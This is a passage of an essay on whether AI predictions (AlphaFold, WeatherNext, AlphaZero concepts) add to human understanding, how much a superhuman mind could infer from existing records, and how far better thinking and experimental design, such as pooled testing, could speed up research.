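Predictions can help people combine techniques if they already know what they want to combine. Some bacteria use a structure like a syringe to inject proteins into insect cells. Joseph Kreitz and colleagues (2023) wanted to use it on human cells. They used AlphaFold to predict the shape of the fibre that recognises the target cell, saw which part to replace, and delivered proteins into human cells with the altered syringe. They already understood what the fibre did and lacked only its shape.

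HCCA combines forecasts with even less understanding, since it needs only a record of each model's past accuracy. But a meteorologist cannot take whatever WeatherNext's weights contain about how storms strengthen and apply it to a different problem, the way the Wright brothers applied what they knew about balancing a bicycle to flying. It would first have to be in a form that someone could think about separately from the model.

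However, WeatherNext has raised a new question for meteorologists, who had thought that accurate forecasts of a storm's strength required very fine detail. The model works on a grid of squares 28 kilometres wide, which Google DeepMind describes as 100 times coarser than traditional models. A smaller version with squares of 111 kilometres also does well. DeepMind calls it an open question how its models predict so accurately from such coarse data, and the question adds to Mokyr's feedback loop only if somebody answers it.

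### Borrowing answers

In *Intellectual Debt*, the law and technology scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2022) compares using unexplained answers to borrowing money, because people benefit at once and promise themselves they will find the explanation later. His example is aspirin, which he says went unexplained from 1897 to 1995, although John Vane had explained a good part of how it works in 1971. Zittrain accepts that this debt is often worth taking on, since it would be pedantic to refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knows how it works.

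Zittrain's most concrete worry is that people cannot foresee how an unexplained system will fail. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology altered a photograph of a cat in a way people could not see, and a Google image recogniser classified it as guacamole. They also painted a model turtle so that the recogniser classified it as a rifle from every angle. People could not have predicted either mistake from the recogniser's high score on ordinary photographs.

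Unexplained techniques can also interact. Ten unexplained drugs can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, so testing every pair soon becomes impractical, let alone every larger combination. Zittrain expects the same problem with machine-learning models that use one another's output. He also fears that research will shift towards companies that are content with answers, leaving nobody to look for the theory. He proposes a public "balance sheet" that records where society relies on unexplained models, so that researchers know which models to explain first.

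By this standard, hurricane forecasting is a fairly safe field in which to rely on models that cannot be explained. Forecasters find out within days whether a prediction was right, and they can compare it with physics-based models. But Dan Brown, who heads operations at the National Hurricane Center, told AFP that developers trained the AI models on a baseline built with physics-based models. A weather service that abandoned physics-based models because the AI models were more accurate would lose its best independent check and possibly a source of future training data.

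In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn that scientists who use AI tools may believe they understand a subject better than they do. Scientists may also mistake the questions AI can answer for all the questions worth asking. A laboratory that relied on AlphaFold might, for example, neglect proteins that have no single stable shape. Messeri and Crockett think scientists could produce more while understanding less. Their argument draws mainly on psychology and the study of scientific communities, and it does not show how often this has happened in laboratories that use AI.

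Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, takes nearly the opposite view in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", and points out that people use satellite navigation without any expertise. Mokyr would agree that users can do without the explanation, but this is a poor example for Nguyen's purpose, because the engineers who built the system understood it very well. They had to correct its clocks for relativity, or positions would have drifted by kilometres a day.

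The history of scurvy supports Nguyen better. A network that predicted a juice's potency against scurvy would have served the navy as well as the guinea-pig test did. It would have saved lives before vitamin C was identified, although it would not have led anyone to the vitamin.

### Can people get the ideas out?

If researchers could extract the regularities from a network and teach them to people, those regularities would clearly belong to the epistemic base. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became better than any human at chess by playing against itself.

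AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The team compared the numbers inside its network for positions in the continuations it chose with those for positions in inferior ones it had considered. They treated a concept as a list of weights, *v*, that had to score the chosen continuation at least as high as the inferior one at every step. This means *v* · *z*<sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sup>−</sup>, where *z*<sup>+</sup> and *z*<sup>−</sup> are the network's numbers for the chosen and inferior continuations. The team also kept *v* as simple as possible so that it would pick out one idea instead of a mixture.

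The team kept fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidate concepts. They first tried to teach each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero by training it on positions that illustrated the concept, and discarded 97.6 percent. They then removed 27.1 percent of the remainder because these fitted human games at least as well as AlphaZero's.

Four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then attempted puzzles based on some of these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts below follow from the published percentages and the number of puzzles each player saw:

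| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The result is encouraging but weak. The fourth player improved by only one puzzle, and the later puzzles may have been easier. No comparison group of grandmasters studied other AlphaZero positions, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the concepts themselves. The team did make that comparison with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned a concept faster from positions chosen to illustrate it than from random ones.

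One grandmaster seems to have failed to learn a concept that involved giving up material for space. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before studying but missed it in another afterwards. In general, AlphaZero gave less weight than people do to the value of the pieces and switched more readily between the two sides of the board. In one plan, it used a bishop to provoke a small weakness near the opposing king, which made a later queen sacrifice work.

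The grandmasters learned from examples, without a written statement of any concept. In Mokyr's terms, they may have gained competence more than propositional knowledge, since they could find some of the right moves, perhaps without being able to state a general rule. This is also easy to try in chess, because the rules are known and a strong program can check any move.

Mathematicians have gone further and used a pattern found by a neural network to reach a theorem, though they had to work out the reason for the pattern themselves. Alex Davies and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict one property of a knot, its signature, from measurements of the knot's geometry. The network did much better than chance, which suggested that the signature and the geometry were connected. The researchers then found that three of the measurements affected its predictions far more than the rest. Two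 mathematicians on the team used these three to propose a formula, corrected it after finding counterexamples, and proved the corrected version.

### Whose understanding matters?

By 2026 AI systems could prove major theorems directly. Computers can check such proofs, so a proof may be certain even if no person has grasped its main idea. In September, Terence Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) presented a statement by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but object to AI companies using those problems as a benchmark. They write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

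After somebody solved a famous problem, other mathematicians used to discuss the solution, simplify it and connect it to earlier work, until students could learn it from a textbook. Some of the ideas eventually became tools for everyone. The medallists fear that a flood of true-or-false answers will stop this process, because people must be willing to develop the ideas that AI conceives. In Mokyr's terms, publishing a proof makes it available, but teachers and textbooks make its ideas easy to learn.

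Nguyen replies that mathematicians already use theorems they do not fully understand. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for instance, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He thinks computer-verified machine proofs would add to mathematicians' tools in the same way. But different people understood different parts of the classification, so a mathematician with a question could ask one of them. A mathematician could not do that with a machine proof that nobody had studied, unless the AI system could explain it.

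In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, disagrees with the statement for another reason. He argues that some mathematicians want understanding mainly so that they can solve problems, while others solve problems mainly to gain understanding, and that neither attitude is wrong. His group in Cambridge had tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by working out how people do it. Language models now prove such theorems without the group's insights, though Gowers still considers the group's work valuable.

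In Mokyr's account, inventors need not understand a technique themselves if they can reach someone who does. An AI system could replace that expert if it could identify which changes to the technique would work, explain why, and specify when that explanation would fail. AlphaFold and WeatherNext cannot do this because each makes only one kind of prediction. If more general systems could, and could also choose which questions to investigate next, techniques might keep improving while people understood them less and less. The medallists would regard that as a failure, but it would not contradict Mokyr's thesis, which concerns whether techniques keep improving.

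## How much could a superhuman mind infer from existing records?

A superhuman mind that had read everything on record could probably supply a good deal of missing propositional knowledge without running an experiment. Some of the missing knowledge follows from accepted laws, and some is already in print, scattered across papers that nobody has read together. The rest depends on facts that nobody has measured, and reasoning can only narrow down what those facts might be. People who disagree about how far pure thought can go mostly disagree about how much of the missing knowledge falls into this last group.

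### How little data an ideal reasoner needs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made the boldest case for inference in *That Alien Message*, a story with commentary published in May 2008. In the story, people have an average IQ of 140. One day stars across the galaxy start to change, one each second as seen from Earth. Each becomes either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, so each change carries one bit. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, and the 4,194,304 bits form a picture of another universe. A new picture arrives every ten years, and by the third, physicists have worked out much of how objects move in that universe, which has five dimensions of space.

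Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's mechanics.

His argument rests on the fact that a bit of evidence can, on average, eliminate at most half of the probability spread over the remaining hypotheses. Twenty perfectly informative bits could therefore pick out one hypothesis from about a million, and forty could pick out one from about a trillion. An ordinary 640-by-480 webcam frame, at 24 bits per pixel, contains about 7.4 million bits.

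Yudkowsky's standard of perfection is Solomonoff induction, a procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer could run, gives shorter ones more weight, and updates the weights with each new bit of data. Nobody can build it because it would need unlimited computing power. He uses it to show that the theoretical limit is far above anything people do. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence would fall far short of it.

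The story gives less support to pure thought than its moral implies. After years of work on the first picture, scientists still have two leading theories, one about objects in five dimensions and the other about a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to fixed rules. The first 128 bits of the second picture rule out the known versions of the automaton, and the third picture forces a major change to the surviving theory. These brilliant scientists could think of roughly the right theory after one picture, but they needed more pictures to confirm and correct it.

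### Discoveries that needed no new data

Some discoveries came long after the necessary facts were available. Borda's correction of Parent's waterwheel calculation, for instance, needed only mechanics that Parent could probably have applied in 1704, so a better reasoner might have made it sixty years earlier.

The usual example is Einstein, who completed general relativity in 1915 using geometry that Bernhard Riemann had developed in the 1850s and the old observation that all objects fall at the same rate. Astronomers had also known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly more than Newton's theory allows, by about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) a century. Einstein's theory accounted for the difference. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) treats this as a discovery made from scarce data and argues that it required a leap to a new hypothesis, which can't be made by finding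 patterns in data or deducing consequences.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test based on this case. He would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it arrived at general relativity (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*, 2026). Semafor reported in June 2026 that existing systems would probably fail. But even a system that passed would depend heavily on experimenters' work, since the records of 1911 included two centuries of precise telescope observations.

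John Ziman's remark about the conservation of energy, which Mokyr repeats, makes a stronger claim for deduction. Part of it is easy to confirm. Suppose a body of mass *m* moves along a line at speed *v*, and the force on it depends only on its position *x*. If *V* is its potential energy, Newton's second law becomes *m* d*v*/d*t* = −d*V*/d*x*. Multiplying both sides by *v* gives:

d(½*mv*<sup>2</sup>)/d*t* = −d*V*/d*t*

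The body therefore gains exactly as much kinetic energy as it loses in potential energy. Lagrange included this result in his 1788 treatise on mechanics.

The first law of thermodynamics also covers heat, which does not appear in these equations. It states that a system's internal energy rises by the heat it receives minus the work it does. *Heat, Work, and the First Law of Thermodynamics*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, credits the law to Joule's experiments of the 1840s and calls heat "an enigma" before then. In a post to a physics mailing list, Bob Sciamanda of Edinboro University disputed that anyone could derive the law from Newton, and called the conservation of energy "a leap of faith and a hard sell". He quoted William Barton Rogers, the founder of MIT, who complained as late as 1858 that people discussing it were "plunging into the fog of mysticism".

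Still, a good reasoner could have calculated how much work is equivalent to a unit of heat without Joule's apparatus. Julius Robert Mayer, a German physician, did so in 1842 from figures already in print. Air takes more heat to warm by one degree if it is free to expand than if it is shut in a rigid container. Mayer assumed that all the extra heat goes into pushing back the atmosphere. In modern figures, warming a gram of air by one degree Celsius takes 0.240 calories when it can expand and 0.171 when it cannot, a difference of 0.069. As the air expands, it does 0.287 joules of work. Dividing 0.287 by 0.069 gives about 4.2 joules per calorie, the correct value. Mayer's older data gave about 3.6.

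Mayer's calculation supports a modified version of Ziman's remark. The answer was in the records some years before anyone noticed it, but only because French physicists had measured the properties of air in the early nineteenth century. Those measurements did not exist when Lagrange published his treatise, and he could not have deduced them.

### Connecting what different people know

According to Mokyr, most propositional knowledge is "dormant" at any given time, meaning that no technique uses it. It can become active when prices change or when somebody invents a complementary technique. In the 2003 draft of his handbook chapter, he wrote that the stock of knowledge has grown so large that people need ever better search engines to find the useful parts.

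A superhuman mind that could read everything would reduce access costs to almost nothing. It would revive knowledge that lies dormant because nobody has found it, or because those who have it have never met those who need it. Knowledge that depends on a new material or machine would stay dormant until someone made one. The mind also could not read what artisans never wrote down.

Don Swanson, an American information scientist, showed in 1986 how much a careful reader might find in existing papers. He was studying about 2,000 papers on Raynaud's disease, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow in the cold, and about 1,000 on fish oil. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains that he called such cases "undiscovered public knowledge" because researchers in each field were unaware of work in the other.

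*EpiphaNet* describes how the two sets of papers fitted together. A few reports on Raynaud's patients mentioned that their blood was unusually thick and their red cells unusually stiff. Papers on diet reported that fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds that patients' platelets tended to clump together and that an ingredient of fish oil reduced clumping. Swanson concluded that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, which no paper had proposed. He later connected magnesium with migraine in a similar way.

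In 1989 DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah published a small controlled trial of fish oil in patients with Raynaud's. The oil helped patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not those who had it as a result of another disease. Swanson's argument does not distinguish between these groups, so it took a trial to show which patients would benefit.

Swanson's success would also have been hard to predict. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked everything indirectly linked to Raynaud's by the number of intermediate concepts the two shared. Fish oil came 1,025th, and 1,512th on another measure. For migraine, magnesium came 166th and 458th. Swanson had not searched this way, so the rankings don't measure how well his method worked, but they suggest how many plausible links a large library contains. *A Graph-Based Recovery and Decomposition of Swanson’s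 Hypothesis using Semantic Predications* (2013) recovered the fish oil link partly by machine, but it started with the link already known.

A superhuman mind would judge candidate links far better than a program that counts shared concepts, because it would notice weak studies and discard links that made no biological sense. But thick blood might cause attacks of Raynaud's, result from them, or merely accompany them. If no study has separated these possibilities, even a superhuman mind could not tell from existing records which is true.

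The Royal Navy's files contained a similar undiscovered link. By 1876 they recorded the switch from lemons to limes, the good health of the *Investigator*'s crew before the switch, and the scurvy among Nares's men after it. A reader who connected these facts would have had good reason to suspect the limes, some forty years before Alice Henderson Smith did.

### When two theories fit the same facts

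Bayes' rule limits what any reasoner can learn from a record. The new odds between two theories equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one theory divided by its probability under the other. If the evidence is equally probable under both theories, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Philosophers then say that the evidence underdetermines the theory.

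For example, in the 1760s the Italian naturalist Lazzaro Spallanzani boiled broth in sealed flasks for up to an hour, and no microbes appeared. He concluded that heat had killed the germs. John Needham, an English priest who believed that microbes could arise from lifeless matter, replied that so much boiling had left the broth and the air in the flask unable to produce life.

Suppose a superhuman mind in 1800 starts with odds of 2 to 1 in favour of Needham's theory. Under either theory, a well-boiled, sealed flask has a 95 percent chance of staying clear. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1, so the odds remain 2 to 1 however many flasks stay clear. A faster or deeper thinker would reach the same odds, because the flasks provide no evidence for one theory over the other.

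Pasteur's bent-necked flask was more useful because it let in fresh air but not germs, so the two theories predicted different results. Suppose the broth has a 90 percent chance of staying clear if Spallanzani is right and a 5 percent chance if Needham is. If it stays clear, the likelihood ratio is 18 in Spallanzani's favour, and odds of 2 to 1 against him become 9 to 1 for him.

A reasoner could still do a great deal by thinking in this situation. It might find that one of the theories contradicts itself or predicts something its supporters had missed. It might draw on relevant evidence from elsewhere, such as Francesco Redi's demonstration in 1668 that meat covered with gauze breeds no maggots, which made Spallanzani's view more likely by analogy. It could also have designed Pasteur's flask, which a glassblower of 1800 could have made.

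Defenders of inference often appeal to simplicity to choose between theories that fit the evidence equally well. If each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting odds, a theory ten bits shorter than its rival starts out 1,024 times as likely. This works best for the basic laws of physics, which seem to be short. It does not help with questions such as how much vitamin C a West Indian lime contains, because 10 milligrams is no simpler an answer than 30.

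### What a falling apple leaves open

A computational physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed reply to Yudkowsky in April 2023. The physicist accepts that a superintelligence would learn a great deal from the first few images. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, for example, the superintelligence could work out that it was a solid three-dimensional object. But the returns would diminish quickly. At 30 frames a second, a falling apple drops about 11 millimetres further in each interval than in the one before. Three frames give one value for its acceleration and a fourth shows whether the acceleration is constant, but the two-thousandth adds almost nothing.

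To infer Newton's law of gravity, the mind would have to realise that masses attract each other, and the video does not show this. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds each would move about a billionth of a metre, hundreds of times less than the wavelength of visible light. (The reply gives about a tenth of that distance, apparently because it omits dividing the force by the apple's mass, but this does not affect the argument.) A gentle breeze would push billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured such an attraction in 1798 by hanging small balls from a delicate balance near lead balls weighing about 160 kilograms each, in a case that kept out draughts.

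The images also fit many other explanations. The camera could be aboard an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull on everything with a constant force. To reach Newton's explanation, the mind would have to imagine an unseen object more than 10<sup>25</sup> times as heavy as the apple. The difference between Newton's and Einstein's theories shows up only in measurements such as those of Mercury's orbit, or of starlight bending by less than a thousandth of a degree as it grazes the Sun. titotal illustrated the article with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither theory of gravity.

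Defenders of Yudkowsky point out that he said only that general relativity would be under consideration, not that it would be probable. They also argue that the laws of physics would fit into about a kilobyte, while a few images hold megabytes, which leaves plenty of room for evidence. They add that some of the rival theories are less natural than they look. An influence that spreads evenly from a point in three dimensions covers a sphere of area 4π*r*<sup>2</sup>, so a force that weakens with the square of the distance is an obvious guess. Einstein also treated the resemblance between gravity and the force felt in an accelerating spaceship as a clue.

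The argument about kilobytes is incomplete because a hypothesis that explains an image must describe the camera, the planet and the apple as well as the laws. Those descriptions may be much longer than the laws, and a reasoner who prefers short hypotheses might choose stranger physics if it simplified the rest of the hypothesis. Most of the megabytes may also be irrelevant. As the reply observes, a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on records no more than a toy camera. Yudkowsky's own account of the limits allows for this, since he holds that a bit carries no information about a quantity it doesn't correlate with.

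An earlier discussion, *minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, defends him with evidence from real machines. A program at Cornell University had found laws of motion in recordings of swinging pendulums, and a robot called Adam had made discoveries about yeast. It argues that if narrow machines could do simple science much faster than people, we should think it more likely that a superintelligence could do hard science from very little data. But people at Cornell had chosen what to record, and Adam ran its own experiments, so neither worked from whatever happened to be in front of a camera.

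A superhuman mind could list general relativity as a possibility after seeing very little, such as a falling apple, but that evidence could not show that the theory was true. The list's usefulness to an engineer would depend on its length and on how easily someone could test the entries. As the reply acknowledges, nobody expects a real system to have so little data. But a system with a complete library would face the same problem if none of the books contained the measurement needed to decide the question.

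### Where simulation can replace experiment

If scientists know the relevant laws and the starting conditions, they can calculate an outcome instead of observing it. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unseen planet should be. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within about one degree of that position. A superhuman mind could make similar calculations for many problems that engineers now settle by building prototypes.

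Le Verrier then tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way, with an unseen planet called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it does not exist. Le Verrier's arithmetic was sound both times. Newton's law was accurate enough for Uranus but not for Mercury, and no calculation that assumed the law could have revealed this. A computer simulation likewise tests only the consequences of its equations, although Mokyr suggests that simulation may be the ultimate example of what Bacon called vexing nature.

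Computing power is another limit. The equations of quantum mechanics cover almost all of chemistry, but an exact description of *n* interacting particles, each with two possible states, takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> numbers. Describing 50 particles takes about 10<sup>15</sup> numbers, and describing 300 takes about 10<sup>90</sup>, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations, which work well for many small molecules but less reliably for large, flexible ones in water.

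A superhuman mind would presumably find better approximations. Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, holds that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no faster way to find out what they will do than to work through every step. But he also argues that every such system contains "pockets of reducibility", regularities that allow a shortcut, and that brains rely on these to deal with the world. AlphaFold seems to have found such a shortcut for protein folding, but only by training on structures that experimenters had already measured.

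In chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors in the starting conditions grow exponentially. If they double every two days, measuring the starting weather ten times as accurately extends a forecast by less than a week, because errors grow tenfold in about 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 days. Even a perfect model run on an unlimited computer would need those measurements. The model would still be useful for questions about averages, such as how often hurricanes form in a warmer ocean, which do not depend on every detail of today's weather.

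Often the existing records lack a necessary number. To simulate how heat sterilizes a can of clams, a program needs the rate at which heat passes through clams and the rate at which bacterial spores die at each temperature. In principle it could calculate the death rate from the spores' molecules, but somebody would first have to establish what those molecules are and how they are arranged, which is much harder than heating some spores and counting the survivors.

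### Canning and scurvy in 1800

Suppose that in 1800, soon after Appert began his experiments, a superhuman mind had the contents of every European library but no laboratory. The table sorts what it would have needed to know.

| | Canning | Scurvy |
|---|---|---|
| Could be deduced | How heating time depends on the size of the container | Almost nothing |
| Recorded but unconnected | Microbes, sealed flasks and the pressure cooker | The value of fresh vegetables, and the failure of acids in Lind's trial |
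| Never measured | How much heat kills the spores in each food | How strong each juice is, how much a sailor needs, and which animals get scurvy |

For canning, the mind could have worked out why very large tins are dangerous. If heat flows through solid food in proportion to differences in temperature, the time it takes to reach the middle rises with the square of the distance. A twenty-pound tin is about 2.7 times as wide as a one-pound tin of the same shape, so its contents take about 7.4 times as long to heat. Joseph Fourier published the full theory in 1822, but a good enough mathematician could have derived this rule in 1800, and applying it might have kept some of the Royal Navy's tinned meat from going putrid.

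The library also held most of what the mind needed to invent pressure canning. Leeuwenhoek had described microbes, and Spallanzani had shown that broth keeps if it is sealed and boiled for long enough. He had also found that some of the smallest microbes survived half an hour of boiling. Denis Papin had published a design for a pressure cooker in 1681. Someone who put these together could have recommended heating sealed food above the boiling point of water decades before canners did. Needham's theory of spontaneous generation would have led to much the same advice, so the mind would not have had to settle that argument first.

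A superhuman mind could not have known how much heat to use to preserve food. Spallanzani's results suggested boiling food for longer, which would have failed with clams. The mind could have recommended a very high temperature for everything to leave a wide margin of safety, but that would have overcooked much of the food, and Appert's customers were paying for peas that tasted fresh.

Deduction would have been almost useless for scurvy, because humans' inability to make vitamin C is an accident of evolution that no law of physics or chemistry known in 1800 implied.

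Reading would have helped more. In 1734 Johann Bachstrom, a physician working in the Netherlands, argued that scurvy came purely from a lack of fresh vegetables, and Lind discussed his book. Lind's trial should also have cast doubt on the belief that acid was the cure. Suppose that each pair of men given an acid had an 80 percent chance of improving if any acid works, and a 10 percent chance if not. Neither the pair given vinegar nor the pair given dilute sulphuric acid recovered. The chance of this is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if acid works and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if it does not, a ratio of about 20 to 1 against acid. These percentages are invented and the trial was tiny, but the result still clearly counts against acid. The navy could have inferred from it that limes might not replace lemons just because they were as sour.

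Even with the warning, nobody would have known how strong lime juice was against scurvy. Chemists in 1800 had not identified the substance that prevents the disease, so they could not measure it, and nobody yet knew that guinea pigs get scurvy. A superhuman mind could have advised the navy to feed ship's biscuit to one kind of animal after another until one fell ill, but somebody would still have had to keep the animals and wait for the result.

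## How far could a superhuman mind speed up the remaining experiments?

A superhuman mind could probably take years off most research projects by running fewer and better experiments, but the remaining experiments would still take time. AI optimists and sceptics largely agree on this. They disagree about how much of today's research time is unavoidable waiting, such as the days or weeks a cell culture needs to grow, and how much comes from poorly chosen experiments or too few people and machines.

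### Thinkism

In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the title word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He quotes a prediction that the first AI smarter than people would, within hours, take over the internet's spare computing power and work out how to design proteins. It would then email orders to laboratories, and two days later a courier would deliver the parts of a tiny machine that can build better machines. Kelly argues that "not much" would happen on the day after such an AI appeared.

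He thinks the prediction confuses intelligence with work. Nobody could learn how cells age by reading every published paper and thinking hard, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Experiments on living things take "calendar time". Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A computer simulation can run faster than a real cell, but scientists still have to check it against real cells, which live at their normal speed.

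AlphaFold has made one step in the prediction that Kelly mocks look less absurd. But Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that the experiments behind AlphaFold's training data took doctoral students a combined 100,000 years.

Kelly accepts that a superhuman AI would speed up science and ask questions that no human would. His argument rules out instant results, but it doesn't show whether ten years of research would shrink to five years or to five months. In a shorter version, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he adds that science needs imagination, persistence and intuition as well as IQ, and that people can supply these. This point is weak because a superhuman mind would have those qualities too, but his point about missing data applies to any kind of mind.

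### Returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also rejects instant results but expects much more from intelligence than Kelly does. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of copies of an AI system, each smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He then asks how much extra intelligence would add when other things stay scarce. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Mokyr's comparison of the epistemic base to farmland rests on the same principle, except that here the scarce input is everything research needs besides thought. Amodei lists five such limits:

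- the speed of the outside world, including cells, animals, hardware and people
- missing data, as in particle physics, where theorists have more theories than they can test
- complexity, since even a very powerful AI could not predict a chaotic system much further ahead
- human constraints, such as laws, habits and the duty not to harm anyone
- the laws of physics

He expects these limits to hold AI back at first. Over time AI would find ways around most of them, for example by inventing a test on cells that replaces one on live animals.

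Amodei guesses that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in the same period, but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year. Both scenarios require at least 100 years of progress a year, but the second is harder because some experiments have to follow one another, and one year may be too short for even a single series. In ten years, laboratories could finish several series one after another and run thousands side by side.

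His case for a large speed-up rests on the history of research tools. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than lengthy searching. But successful scientists also get more money and better laboratories, which may partly explain the pattern.

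Amodei also argues that many discoveries could have come sooner. His example is CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, which biologists had known about since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn into a gene-editing tool. But in 1987 they had found only a puzzling series of repeats in bacterial DNA. Researchers first compared the stretches between the repeats with recorded viral DNA in 2005, and proposed that bacteria use them for defence. An experiment confirmed this in 2007. A better mind could have made the comparison earlier, but only after other scientists had sequenced the viruses.

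Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, give more weight to people and institutions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Slides by Narayanan on the World Bank's website list obstacles at every stage from invention to widespread use, including safety, the time people need to learn, and changes to organisations and laws. He expects AI to transform society over decades. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he also argues that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks in organisations. This takes time, and some people may not want a system tested on them while it still makes mistakes.

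Much of this concerns how quickly people adopt a technique rather than how quickly anyone can learn why it works. But learning depends on adoption when researchers can learn only from users. For example, a drug company may discover a rare side effect only after many patients have taken the drug.

### Finding one compound among 1,024

A simple search shows which delays better thinking can remove. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a bacterium, and each test takes a week and gives a yes or a no. Testing the compounds one at a time would take about 512 tests on average, or almost ten years.

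The laboratory could instead mix 512 of the compounds and test the mixture. If the bacteria die, the active compound is in the mixture. Otherwise, it is among the other 512. Each further test halves the number of candidates, so only one is left after ten weeks.

This method grew out of a 1943 paper by the American economist Robert Dorfman. He wanted to screen army recruits for syphilis with fewer tests by mixing their blood samples (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, *Group Testing*, 2019). A negative result would clear everyone in the pool.

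The laboratory can also choose all its pools in advance and test them in the same week. With eight compounds, numbered 0 to 7, it needs three pools:

- Pool A contains compounds 4, 5, 6 and 7.
- Pool B contains compounds 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Pool C contains compounds 1, 3, 5 and 7.

If pools A and C kill the bacteria but pool B does not, the active compound must be number 5, because it is the only compound in A and C but not in B. Each compound produces its own pattern of results, and compound 0 produces three negatives. Ten overlapping pools of 512 compounds each give 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, patterns, one for every compound.

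| Method | Tests | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compound at a time | about 512 on average | about 512 | almost 10 years |
| Every compound separately, all at once | 1,024 | 1 | 1 week |
| Halving the candidates | 10 | 10 | 10 weeks |
| Ten overlapping pools | 10 | 1 | 1 week |

Testing every compound at once is as fast as using the overlapping pools and takes no cleverness, but it needs about a hundred times as many tests. Good design therefore matters most when tests are expensive. No method finishes in less than a week. Nine yes-or-no tests can't guarantee success, because they can produce only 512 patterns of results. A superhuman mind could manage with fewer than ten tests only if it already knew something about the compounds. For instance, if it could use chemistry to rule out all but 32, five tests would be enough.

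#### When pooling fails

The example assumes that exactly one compound is active. If compounds 1 and 4 were both active in the smaller version, pools A and C would kill the bacteria and the laboratory would wrongly choose compound 5. If none were active, the results would look the same as if compound 0 were. The compounds must also work when mixed, without reacting together or hiding one another's effects. Aldridge and his colleagues point out that too much healthy blood in a pool could dilute the signs of syphilis until the test missed them.

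The tests must also be free of errors. If each has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, all ten will be right only about 60 percent of the time. Running each test three times and taking the majority result raises this to about 93 percent, but takes 30 tests. Some things can't be pooled at all, such as 512 experimental drugs that a doctor can't give to one patient at once.

The laboratory could choose its pools in advance only because it could list every possible answer before it started. In much research, scientists need one result before they know what to try next. Suppose a project has five rounds of three months each, and each result points to one of ten possible next experiments. Running the experiments in order takes five experiments and 15 months. To finish in three months, researchers would have to run every possible experiment at once, for a total of 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 =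 11,111. If a better theory ruled out all but two of the ten options each time, they would need only 31, so understanding can make it practical to work in parallel.

### The bottleneck formula

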